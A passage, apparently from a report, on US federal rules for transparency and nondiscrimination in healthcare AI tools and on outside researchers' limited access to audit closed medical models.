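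A separate federal rule, issued in December 2023, covered predictive tools in certified health-record software. It required developers to tell users how representative the training data were and how they had checked for fairness. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing this requirement.

A 2024 rule under the Affordable Care Act bars healthcare organisations that receive federal money from discriminating through the tools they use to support decisions about patient care. They must make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or certain other attributes as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A chest X-ray model may detect race in the pixels without taking it as a recorded input, so a hospital's search could overlook it, although the general ban would still apply. Queiroz and colleagues cite a finding that only 44% of American institutions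 reported evaluating their models for bias.

None of these rules gives outside researchers a right to test a medical model or see its training data. As Cen and Alur note, Europe's Digital Services Act includes special access for researchers, but it covers online platforms and search engines. Researchers who want to audit a closed medical model still need access from its developer or help from a hospital that uses it.
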